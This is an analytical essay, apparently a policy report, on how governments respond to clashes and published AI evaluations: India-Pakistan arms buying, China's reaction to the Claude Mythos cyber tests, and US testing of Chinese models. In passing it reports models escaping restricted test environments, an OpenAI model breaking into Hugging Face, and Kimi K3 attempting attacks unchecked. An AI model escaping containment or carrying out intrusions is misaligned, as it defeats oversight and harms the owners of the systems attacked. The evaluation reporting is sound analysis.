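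The first night is also weak evidence about which country had the better fighter. General Anil Chauhan, India's defence chief, said India found its tactical mistakes, corrected them and flew again two days later. Niazi reads the pause as a sign of shock. On either reading, the losses depended partly on tactics that India could change in two days.

### What India and Pakistan bought afterwards

Outlook India's *One Year After Operation Sindoor* reports that India's defence ministry approved purchases worth 6.81 trillion rupees (about $75 billion) in the year after the operation, up from 1.76 trillion the year before. In *A precarious peace due to a new arms race in South Asia*, Khan (2026) quotes Arzan Tarapore of Stanford, who thinks the fighting clearly shaped India's priorities.

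Almost half of that total may have had little to do with the fighting. In February 2026 India approved the purchase of 114 Rafales, with missiles, for almost $36 billion. India's air force had been trying to buy more than 100 new fighters for years because its old ones were wearing out. In Vedomosti's *Зачем Индия собирается купить французские истребители за $35,9 млрд* (2026), one Russian analyst said the fighting had sobered India by showing that it had no advantage in quality over Pakistan's air force. Another called the choice of the Rafale political, meant to strengthen ties with France. In *India clears the way for landmark deal to acquire French Rafale jets*, Pasricha (2026) also quotes an analyst on the two countries' shared wish for strategic independence.

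If the annual total includes the Rafales, the rest is still about twice the previous year's figure. But an approval only allows officials to start buying, and India's approvals can take years to become contracts.

The emergency purchases are better evidence, because the timing fits and the purchases match what happened in the air. Days after the ceasefire, India let its armed forces skip the normal purchasing process, and they signed contracts worth about 300 billion rupees (over $3 billion), mostly for drones, defences against drones, radars and electronic warfare. Pasricha (2026) reports in *India to acquire more air defense systems and drones for modern warfare* that India also plans to buy more S-400s, the Russian air-defence system that it thought had worked well in the fighting.

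Even so, this was India's sixth round of emergency buying since 2016, and the Carnegie Endowment's account of the earlier rounds suggests that a clash mainly speeds up purchases the military already wants. India's army had chosen a Russian shoulder-fired missile, the Igla-S, but the deal was stuck in the normal process for more than a decade. After India and Pakistan exchanged air strikes in 2019, the army got some of the missiles under the emergency rules. The fighting had made further delay politically embarrassing, which years of written requirements had failed to do, but it hadn't shown anyone that the missile was needed.

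Some purchases credited to a clash were decided before it. India decided to buy its first Rafales in 2012, according to Vedomosti, and ordered its S-400s in 2018, according to Indian Defence News. Yet Indian Defence News' *India Accelerates Military Modernisation One Year After Operation Sindoor* (2026) counts both among the results of the 2019 fighting. It also treats an S-400 squadron that arrived in April 2026 under the 2018 order as part of the response to the 2025 clash.

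Pakistan raised its defence budget by about a fifth in June 2025 and in August announced a new rocket force, which looks like a direct response to India's missile strikes. The Carnegie Endowment mentions reports that Pakistan wants 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, but Pakistan's air chief was already talking about buying a Chinese stealth fighter in January 2024.

India's defence secretary, R. K. Singh, told a conference in 2026 that Operation Sindoor and the wars in Ukraine and West Asia had all shown the need for long-range weapons, layered air defences and large stocks of ammunition. Any of these three conflicts could have influenced an order for drones that India placed that spring.

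### What a test can and cannot replace

China says that Pakistani J-10CEs beat Qatar's European-built Typhoons nine times out of nine in simulated combat in 2024, according to Defence Blog's *India says six Pakistani warplanes downed in May*. In principle, an analyst could learn more about the two aircraft from nine practice fights with agreed starting positions than from one night of confused fighting over Kashmir. Organisers can repeat an exercise and change one thing at a time, such as the range or the radar. But they also choose the rules, and China chose to publicise a result that made its product look good.

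Clashes are most useful for learning about will, command and supply under pressure. An exercise could not have shown Beijing in 1995 whether Clinton would send carriers, or shown India how its politicians would behave during a three-week mobilisation. Observers can also learn from clashes how quickly an enemy adapts, but only if they keep watching, which Germany did not do in Finland.

Fighting reveals both sides' secrets. When Pakistan fired China's PL-15E air-to-air missile, India learned something about how it performs. Pakistan sent up swarms of small drones partly to map India's air defences. A state whose advantage depends on a secret capability may therefore lose that advantage by using the capability in combat, even if it wins, while a test behind closed doors would have preserved it.

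Tests are also the only way to study a weapon before anyone has used it in war, which is why the US Navy needed an imitation of the DF-21D. They have a further advantage for AI, because film of a drone strike may show what the drone hit, but not whether a person or a program chose the target, or how often the same software had failed that day. An evaluator with access to the system can run it a thousand times and count the failures, although the count will not show whether an army would trust the system in battle.

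## China's response to the published tests of Claude Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute had that kind of access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it ran its main attack simulation only ten times. The institute's results and Anthropic's claims about the model led to the fullest case so far of a rival state reacting to a published AI evaluation. Over the next six months, Chinese analysts, companies, the state security minister and finally the commerce ministry all responded. It is hard to tell what they were responding to, because Anthropic announced on the same day what Mythos could do and that almost nobody would be allowed to use it.

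### What Anthropic and the institute published

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. It said the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and that some of this ability came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* gives two of the company's examples: the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and it escaped from a restricted test environment.

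The company did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and gave them $100 million in usage credits. The group soon grew to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but it included no Chinese ones.

AISI published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Another test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22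 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

A later version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That is double the earlier success rate, but with so few attempts, luck would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The later version also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had done so before.

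The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain. XBOW, a security company that also tested the model, called it a major advance but found that giving a cheaper model more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

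### From commentary to calls for a Chinese Mythos

Few Chinese observers openly doubted Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk, which translated several early reactions. This is surprising, because Anthropic is the American AI company most openly hostile to Beijing, and some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI". A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to hold the model back. Its sister publication, Founder Park, was more suspicious and compared the business model to collecting protection money. Founder Park also argued that once leading companies stop offering their best models to the public, companies that are behind can't train on the outputs and will find it harder to learn how such models work.

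China analysts at the consulting firm IDC described a more immediate problem. Mythos had found serious flaws in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies also use. Glasswing members could learn about these flaws and fix them early, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own. IDC probably overstated the problem a little, because fixes to open-source software are public and Chinese users would eventually get them too. But they would get them later, and nobody in Glasswing was looking for flaws in purely Chinese products on China's behalf.

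At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank then pressed Anthropic officials to let China use Mythos, and they refused. Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the request reveals more than any commentary does, since a government asks for a model only if it believes the model is worth having and does not already have it. But the claim that Beijing approved it comes only from American officials, and the representative might have acted on their own initiative.

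In June the argument moved from what China lacked to what it should build:

- On 4 June Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, described Glasswing as an "exclusive AI club". Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, concluded that China urgently needed independent capabilities of its own. Western researchers have long linked Li's institute to China's Ministry of State Security.
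- On 16 June nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on the risks Mythos posed to finance, as Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026) reported.
- On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed an equivalent as a deterrent. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, quotes Zhou's complaint that Americans could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems while the Chinese could not even get a look at it.

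Zhou had a product to sell, since at about this time 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, which *Who Controls the Cognitive Infrastructure?* (Preziosa, 2026) says was presented as China's answer to Mythos. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, also promised in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, and in August Z.ai said it had one. Because companies that make such announcements want customers, investors and official favour, the announcements are weaker evidence of capability than the institute's tests. They do show that within four months Mythos had become the standard by which Chinese companies advertised themselves.

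### What officials said, in public and in private

In June the US government imposed export limits that would have stopped even Anthropic's foreign employees from using its most advanced models, and the company withdrew the models from the market. Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access to Mythos, or how (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The US had revoked the order by 6 July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen city government trade bulletin for local exporters. Chatham House blamed the policy changes on several competing motives, including anxiety about China and uncertainty about what the technology could do (*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

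The first sign of new Chinese rules came on 7 July, when Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models and might keep some from public release. In a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai later that month, Xi Jinping praised openness and said that AI must always remain under human control.

Specialists could not tell which message to believe. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published the day after the speech, four contributors forecast how Beijing would treat the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. One gave a 65% chance to a staged release that would start with ministries and trusted companies. Another gave a staged release and an ordinary open release a 45% chance each. A third thought the most likely outcome, at 45%, was that the state would keep the model secret.

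Chinese officials were more worried in private, if Bloomberg's sources were right. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that these sources told Bloomberg in August that Beijing feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented having no access to it even for ordinary use. Washington had also threatened to punish Chinese developers for stealing intellectual property, and Chinese officials were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies, to be used only if Washington acted first. The sanctions were therefore a response to that threat more than to Mythos.

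On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

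China's intelligence chief listed six kinds of risk from AI, beginning with the danger that "hostile forces" would use it to spread rumours and undermine the Communist Party. Cyberattacks were not his main concern. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) says he saw AI mostly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry between states. The English summary in the state newspaper China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), describes the cyber risk without naming either American model.

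Chen asked for a platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews, more research on chips and software, and faster legislation. A security minister would probably have wanted these things anyway. He didn't suggest that China slow down. In the opening, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and urges China to rely on itself (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

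### The draft export controls

A month later, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed export rules. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

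Two of the AI entries cover the abilities that made Mythos famous. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, above certain levels of performance, and would require a licence for AI that helps to find software flaws. Explaining its reasons to journalists, the commerce ministry said that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and would be dangerous if non-state groups obtained it. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's answers in full.

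The ministry called the revision routine, said it was aimed at no particular country, and pointed out that other large economies had their own export controls. Neither the announcement nor these answers mention Mythos, Anthropic or any foreign test.

Large AI models would need an export licence if they met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists them:

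- **Computing power:** at least 10²⁶ operations in training, which no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October.
- **Size:** at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached.
- **Rank:** a place in the world's top ten in evaluations by leading Chinese or foreign testing organisations or large industry platforms, whether for performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

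The condition on rank would give published evaluations a legal effect. If a foreign testing company ranked a Chinese model among the world's top ten, the developer might have to apply for a licence before sending the underlying code abroad. Rankings often disagree, and the draft does not say which ones count. A developer might try to stay out of them, or publish only results that place its model outside the top ten. This would be a clear case of evaluations changing what a state does, but the state would be controlling its own companies' models rather than responding to a rival's.

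The controls are less severe than the list suggests. They would not cover technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services without a licence. Companies that wanted to publish a restricted model openly would get an automatic licence, which the ministry said would let them export it as soon as they reported it. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks the aim is more to monitor exports than to obstruct them. He adds that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, but no such procedure exists yet for technology. He also says officials could later use the new procedure to delay or block a release.

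### Words, money and rules

By early December China had said a great deal about Mythos and similar models but had changed few binding rules. The table shows the official measures that followed the April announcement and those already in place.

| Measure | Status | What existed before Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for AI agents, May | Official guidelines | Warnings about loss of control, from 2024 |
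| AI safety governance framework, September | Guidance, not law | Editions in 2024 and 2025 |
| Registration before export, October | In force | No earlier revision of the export list had included it |
| New export bans and licences, October | Draft | An export list that officials had revised several times since 2001 |

Only the registration requirement is binding so far. Until the final list takes effect, companies must tell the commerce ministry before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or transfer them to foreign control, even if the deal is already in progress. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned on 20 November that it was still unclear exactly which technologies and activities were covered. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar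 PV Technologies* (2026) still described the bans and licences as a proposal.

There is even less evidence about spending. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) says Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and "pushed domestic companies to match the technology", but mentions no budget, subsidy or order. Tang told Z.ai's staff in July that the company would work for two years on AI that can improve itself and invest billions of dollars in understanding how AI makes decisions. These are one company's plans, and they concern AI in general more than cyber security.

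It is also doubtful that Chinese companies could have raced much harder in response, because they were already trying to catch up and were short of chips. A company in that position can still move some of its limited computing power from other work to finding software flaws. Mythos may have led Z.ai and 360 to do this, and the shift would not show up in any total of Chinese spending on AI.

### What set off the response

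The American export limits are the easiest explanation to reject, because China's response began before them and continued after they ended. Washington imposed them in June, after IDC had complained about exclusion and while Li was already calling for independence. It had lifted them by early July, but Chinese officials were still anxious in August. The limits may have strengthened the existing case for self-reliance by showing that Washington could cut off any foreign user overnight.

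Trends that predate the Mythos tests explain much more of China's recent AI policy than the tests do. China adopted a national plan to spread AI throughout its economy in August 2025. A Reuters explainer carried by NDTV traces official Chinese warnings about AI escaping human control to September 2024, so Mythos had little to do with the 2026 framework's concern about loss of control.

The export controls also have other causes. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk points out that the new registration rules would cover this kind of sale. Many of the draft's other AI entries, such as those on chip design and computing clusters, look like attempts to protect valuable intellectual property. Mythos isn't needed to explain the controls on solar panels and gene therapy. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant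 quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), thinks Beijing picked three industries in which it has a growing edge.

Earlier trends explain part of China's response, but not why a think tank asked for this particular model, why regulators and banks met to discuss it by name, or why the minister of state security mentioned it in print. Chen's article comes closest to showing that a publication had an effect, because a senior official named the model and described what it could do. Showing an effect would also require a clear break with earlier policy, which the article lacks.

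The two entries on cyber technology in the October draft might be that break. Officials who had read about Mythos could easily have concluded that a Chinese equivalent would be dangerous in foreign hands, and the July report of possible limits fits this. But by then they had closer examples. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Without internal documents, it is impossible to say which of these mattered most, or whether Chinese intelligence had already reported something similar.

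Chinese complaints are far more about being excluded from Mythos than about the published claims. Claude was never officially available in China, but Chinese programmers used it widely anyway, so Glasswing was the first time Anthropic's best model was really out of their reach. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, Zhou would not have had this complaint, although Chinese security officials might have worried even more about who was using it.

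But exclusion became a grievance only because Anthropic had publicized how capable the model was. If Anthropic had quietly given the same companies the same access, Chinese systems would have been just as exposed, but nobody in Beijing would have been demanding an equivalent. News might have got out anyway, since documents describing the new class of model had leaked to the press before the announcement. Most likely, the published results made people in Beijing want the model, and the restriction made them alarmed to be without it.

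The institute's test results seem to have mattered least. The reactions that ChinaTalk translated in April responded to Anthropic's own announcement, and Zhou's claim that Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster did not come from the institute's tests either. The institute's caveat that its simulation had no defenders also got lost. Li wrote that leading models were powerful enough to penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and national defence, but the institute had shown only that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks in a simulation. This is much like mistaking a prototype missile for a deployed force. By mid-September, according to Martin, vulnerability reports had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen proportionately.

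### Open releases that went ahead

Beijing does not seem to have decided that this kind of capability was too dangerous to spread, since it would presumably have restricted its own companies first. After the Mythos announcement, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 as open-weight models, apparently without close official scrutiny. Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk contributor, thought the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities at all. Four days after the ministries published their draft controls, DeepSeek openly released DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently and that might fall under the new rules.

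Some evidence suggests that Mythos changed little. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that they were months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed distant. A day after Chen's article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering".

There are other explanations, however. Beijing may have judged that these models were not yet as dangerous as Mythos. It also benefits from open models, which win Chinese companies users abroad and help to set technical standards. Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. If Beijing feared Mythos mainly because the Americans had it and China did not, it would have had little reason to stop Chinese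 companies from releasing their own models.

The open releases therefore count against the idea that the evaluation persuaded Beijing that such AI is too dangerous to share, though it may still have persuaded Beijing that China was behind. The October draft is consistent with both ideas, because it would ban the export of the most dangerous cyber technology but let most open releases continue under a licence that officials could one day refuse.

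### Whether Mythos revived talks with Washington

The Mythos announcement may also have encouraged cooperation. The United States and China had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and it had gone badly. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after the announcement, an American Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Mythos was a very important reason for its inclusion. The Hugging Face break-in happened too late to have contributed.

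If so, the American government changed its mind because of an American model. Anthropic's chief executive had said that China might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. The government therefore had reason to fear that Chinese developers would soon build something similar and that criminals or terrorists would get hold of it. It also had a competitive reason to want Chinese safety rules, because reviewing American models before release would delay them while Chinese models caught up.

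Chinese experts noticed that second motive. Some argued, to Geopolitechs or elsewhere, that the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. Others feared that joint testing would become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. On this evidence, the published tests gave the two governments a subject for talks but did little to build trust between them.

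### Governments that were not rivals

Europe offers a partial comparison with China, because most of it was also shut out. Anthropic gave the British government access, but apparently not the European Union. The Decoder argues that this exposed how much the EU depends on the goodwill of American companies, largely because Europe has no comparable products. OpenAI, by contrast, offered to discuss early access to its competing model.

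European governments could read the same test results as China and had much the same problem of unrepaired software. But they did not expect the United States to attack them, and they had no company like Z.ai that could promise an equivalent within months. If exclusion alone explained China's demand for its own Mythos, Europeans should have demanded one as strongly. The Decoder instead describes European dependence, not a crash programme. This suggests that rivalry and the ability to catch up both matter, though one report is far too little to settle the question.

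Singapore gave the most practical official response. Its Cyber Security Agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure and asked their boards to reconsider whether their defences were good enough. The British institute gave similar advice to British organisations, recommending prompt security updates, tighter control over who can use a system, and better records of system activity. These measures work against any attacker and do not require access to Mythos, so China could also have taken them in April.

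## The American response to measurements of Chinese models

On 20 January 2025, just over a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington by releasing R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. The US government has since begun testing Chinese models regularly, threatened their developers with sanctions and repeatedly changed its rules on selling chips to China. Some of these steps came soon after a published measurement, but very few of the official explanations mention one.

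### DeepSeek R1 and the $5.6 million figure

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics contest, and o1 scored 79.2%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 scored 48.9%.

The company had also published a remarkably low training cost for V3, the model from which it built R1. Its technical report put the cost at $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report said plainly that this figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2026 three American security agencies said it also left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distilling American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning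 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with everything American companies were spending on AI. Americans had compared unlike figures in much the same way during the missile gap.

On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier, and the markets had barely reacted. Since then it had released R1 and a free app, which had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The figure caused alarm only once people could try the product, much as one would expect from Yarhi-Milo's work on vivid information.

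Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but he was already pushing for faster AI development before R1 caused alarm. He had revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January and announced Stargate, a $500 billion private data-centre project, the next day. R1 more plausibly influenced his AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. If R1 did prompt that instruction, increased evaluation of Chinese models was one of its clearest effects on American policy.

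### How R1 changed Beijing's confidence

R1 also affected the Chinese government. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that China's leaders seemed surprised by their own developers' success and became much more confident. The leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings, urged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure and promised better AI laws.

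According to the paper, this is part of a longer pattern in which Chinese leaders loosen control of the industry to help it grow when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it again when they feel strong. Between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, Beijing fined and investigated its technology companies and regulated their algorithms. Then ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was softer.

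The economy could also explain much of this pattern. China tightened control when growth was strong and loosened it after growth fell to about 3% in 2022. Singer and Sheehan say that R1 marked the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions, so it's impossible to tell from the earlier swings which mattered more. If confidence matters as much as they think, a strong published result may lead a government to restrain its own companies. The race models leave out this possibility because they treat each competitor as a single decision-maker.

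### What CAISI found

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. The table lists its main public findings on Chinese models. The last row relies on Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

| Published | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 |
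| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model from six months earlier, or four months earlier in cyber skills |
| July 2026, with the UK institute | Kimi K3, cyber skills only | Well below the best American models, but above GLM-5.2 |
| By October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About four months behind |

R1 looks much less impressive in these tests than it did in January 2025. In CAISI's comparison with newer models, R1 scored 87.5% on general knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. But it solved only one in six of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved almost three-quarters. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, but the size of the difference suggests that the scores people were excited about did not show an important weakness.

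Because the Chinese models are open-weight, CAISI can download them and run them on its own servers. It also repeats some of the developer's tests to make sure it has set the model up properly. Some of its own tests are secret, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the two were nearly level on public mathematics tests. Because the test is secret, however, DeepSeek cannot check the result.

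Beijing has reason to distrust an evaluator inside the Commerce Department. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The detailed findings are less one-sided. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and CAISI had committed to a set of tests before it saw the results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known attacks for hijacking AI agents worked on the model. The British institute's own measurement of GLM-5.2's cyber skills was close to CAISI's.

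### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI uses a method from the study of school exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale:

Odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solved a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

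Testers calculate a Chinese model's lag from the date when an American model first matched its score. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI also draws a line through each country's record-setting models and measures how many months apart the lines are.

The margin of error on V4's score is 28 points either way. After GPT-5, the best American scores rose by very roughly 35 to 55 points a month, so the margin equals only two to four weeks of progress at that rate. Published estimates for 2026 differ by far more than that.

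| Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek on V4, April | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI on V4, May | 8 months |
| UK AISI on open-weight models' cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Chow on the apparent lead after Kimi K3, July | Weeks |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank | 3 to 12 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | Up to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. But DeepSeek itself admitted that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months, in a statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

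The measured gap also depends on the skill tested. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cyber tasks but seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. How testers run a model can matter even more. CAISI measured R1 at 25.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, about half the score DeepSeek had reported. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and computing budgets.

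When progress is rapid, a lag in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of an American model released four months earlier. But on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced only ten weeks before GLM-5.2's release, scored 57%.

Evaluators disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing, so speechwriters in Washington can choose among conflicting figures. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted in May that CAISI showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. In cyber skills, the British institute found that open-weight models had been catching up, from a lag of 6 to 10 months for those released in early and mid-2025.

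### Kimi K3 and the accusations of distillation

Chip shares fell sharply in the United States and South Korea after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, as investors feared a repeat of the DeepSeek shock (The Straits Times, *As the US ups the stakes on AI*). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. K3 had fallen from third place to ninth by September, though this did not mean that the model had become worse.

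On 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government would investigate whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones, and that it could impose sanctions if it found theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

The timing suggests that K3 prompted Bessent's threat, but the idea of acting against Chinese models was older. David Sacks had accused DeepSeek of distillation within days of the market fall in January 2025. That summer the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open-source models, but other officials blocked them for fear of holding back innovation. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), which takes this account from the American outlet Axios, adds that some influential figures had since left the administration and that security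 hawks had become more vocal. K3 may have helped the hawks prevail, but they were already gaining influence.

The government's own measurement came two days after Bessent spoke, so it can't have prompted his remarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 failed to produce an attack that could run any code the attacker wanted for any of the 41 software flaws tested, while the best American models succeeded on an average of 20. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

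The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain K3's weakness. A distilled model learns little from requests the original model refuses, and American companies block many requests for attack code. If that is right, K3's general ranking made China look closer to the United States than it was in the skill that most worried American officials.

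On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies alleged that the companies had used proxy services to hide their locations and shared pools of premium accounts, and that Beijing probably knew.

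Beijing replied that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Washington of seeking an AI monopoly. Distillation is indeed a standard technique, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the agencies' narrower charge was that the companies used unauthorised access to obtain restricted capabilities. She described the allegations as still contested.

The NSA, FBI and CISA warned that distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones and had cut their costs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Washington could now interpret a high Chinese score as evidence of copying as well as skill, and as a reason to protect American models better.

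The agencies' advice could also make future measurements less reliable. They recommended that American companies watch for accounts that run day and night, and that they quietly give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model. An outside tester who sends thousands of automated questions without telling the company might be mistaken for a distiller, and could then publish scores for the American model that are too low.

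### Looking for a test in the official record

The clearest official text that relies on an evaluation is a letter Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) quotes the finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and asks what the department will do about it. He does not mention that the same test found K3 well below the best American models. He takes his estimate of the gap, three to six months, from press coverage.

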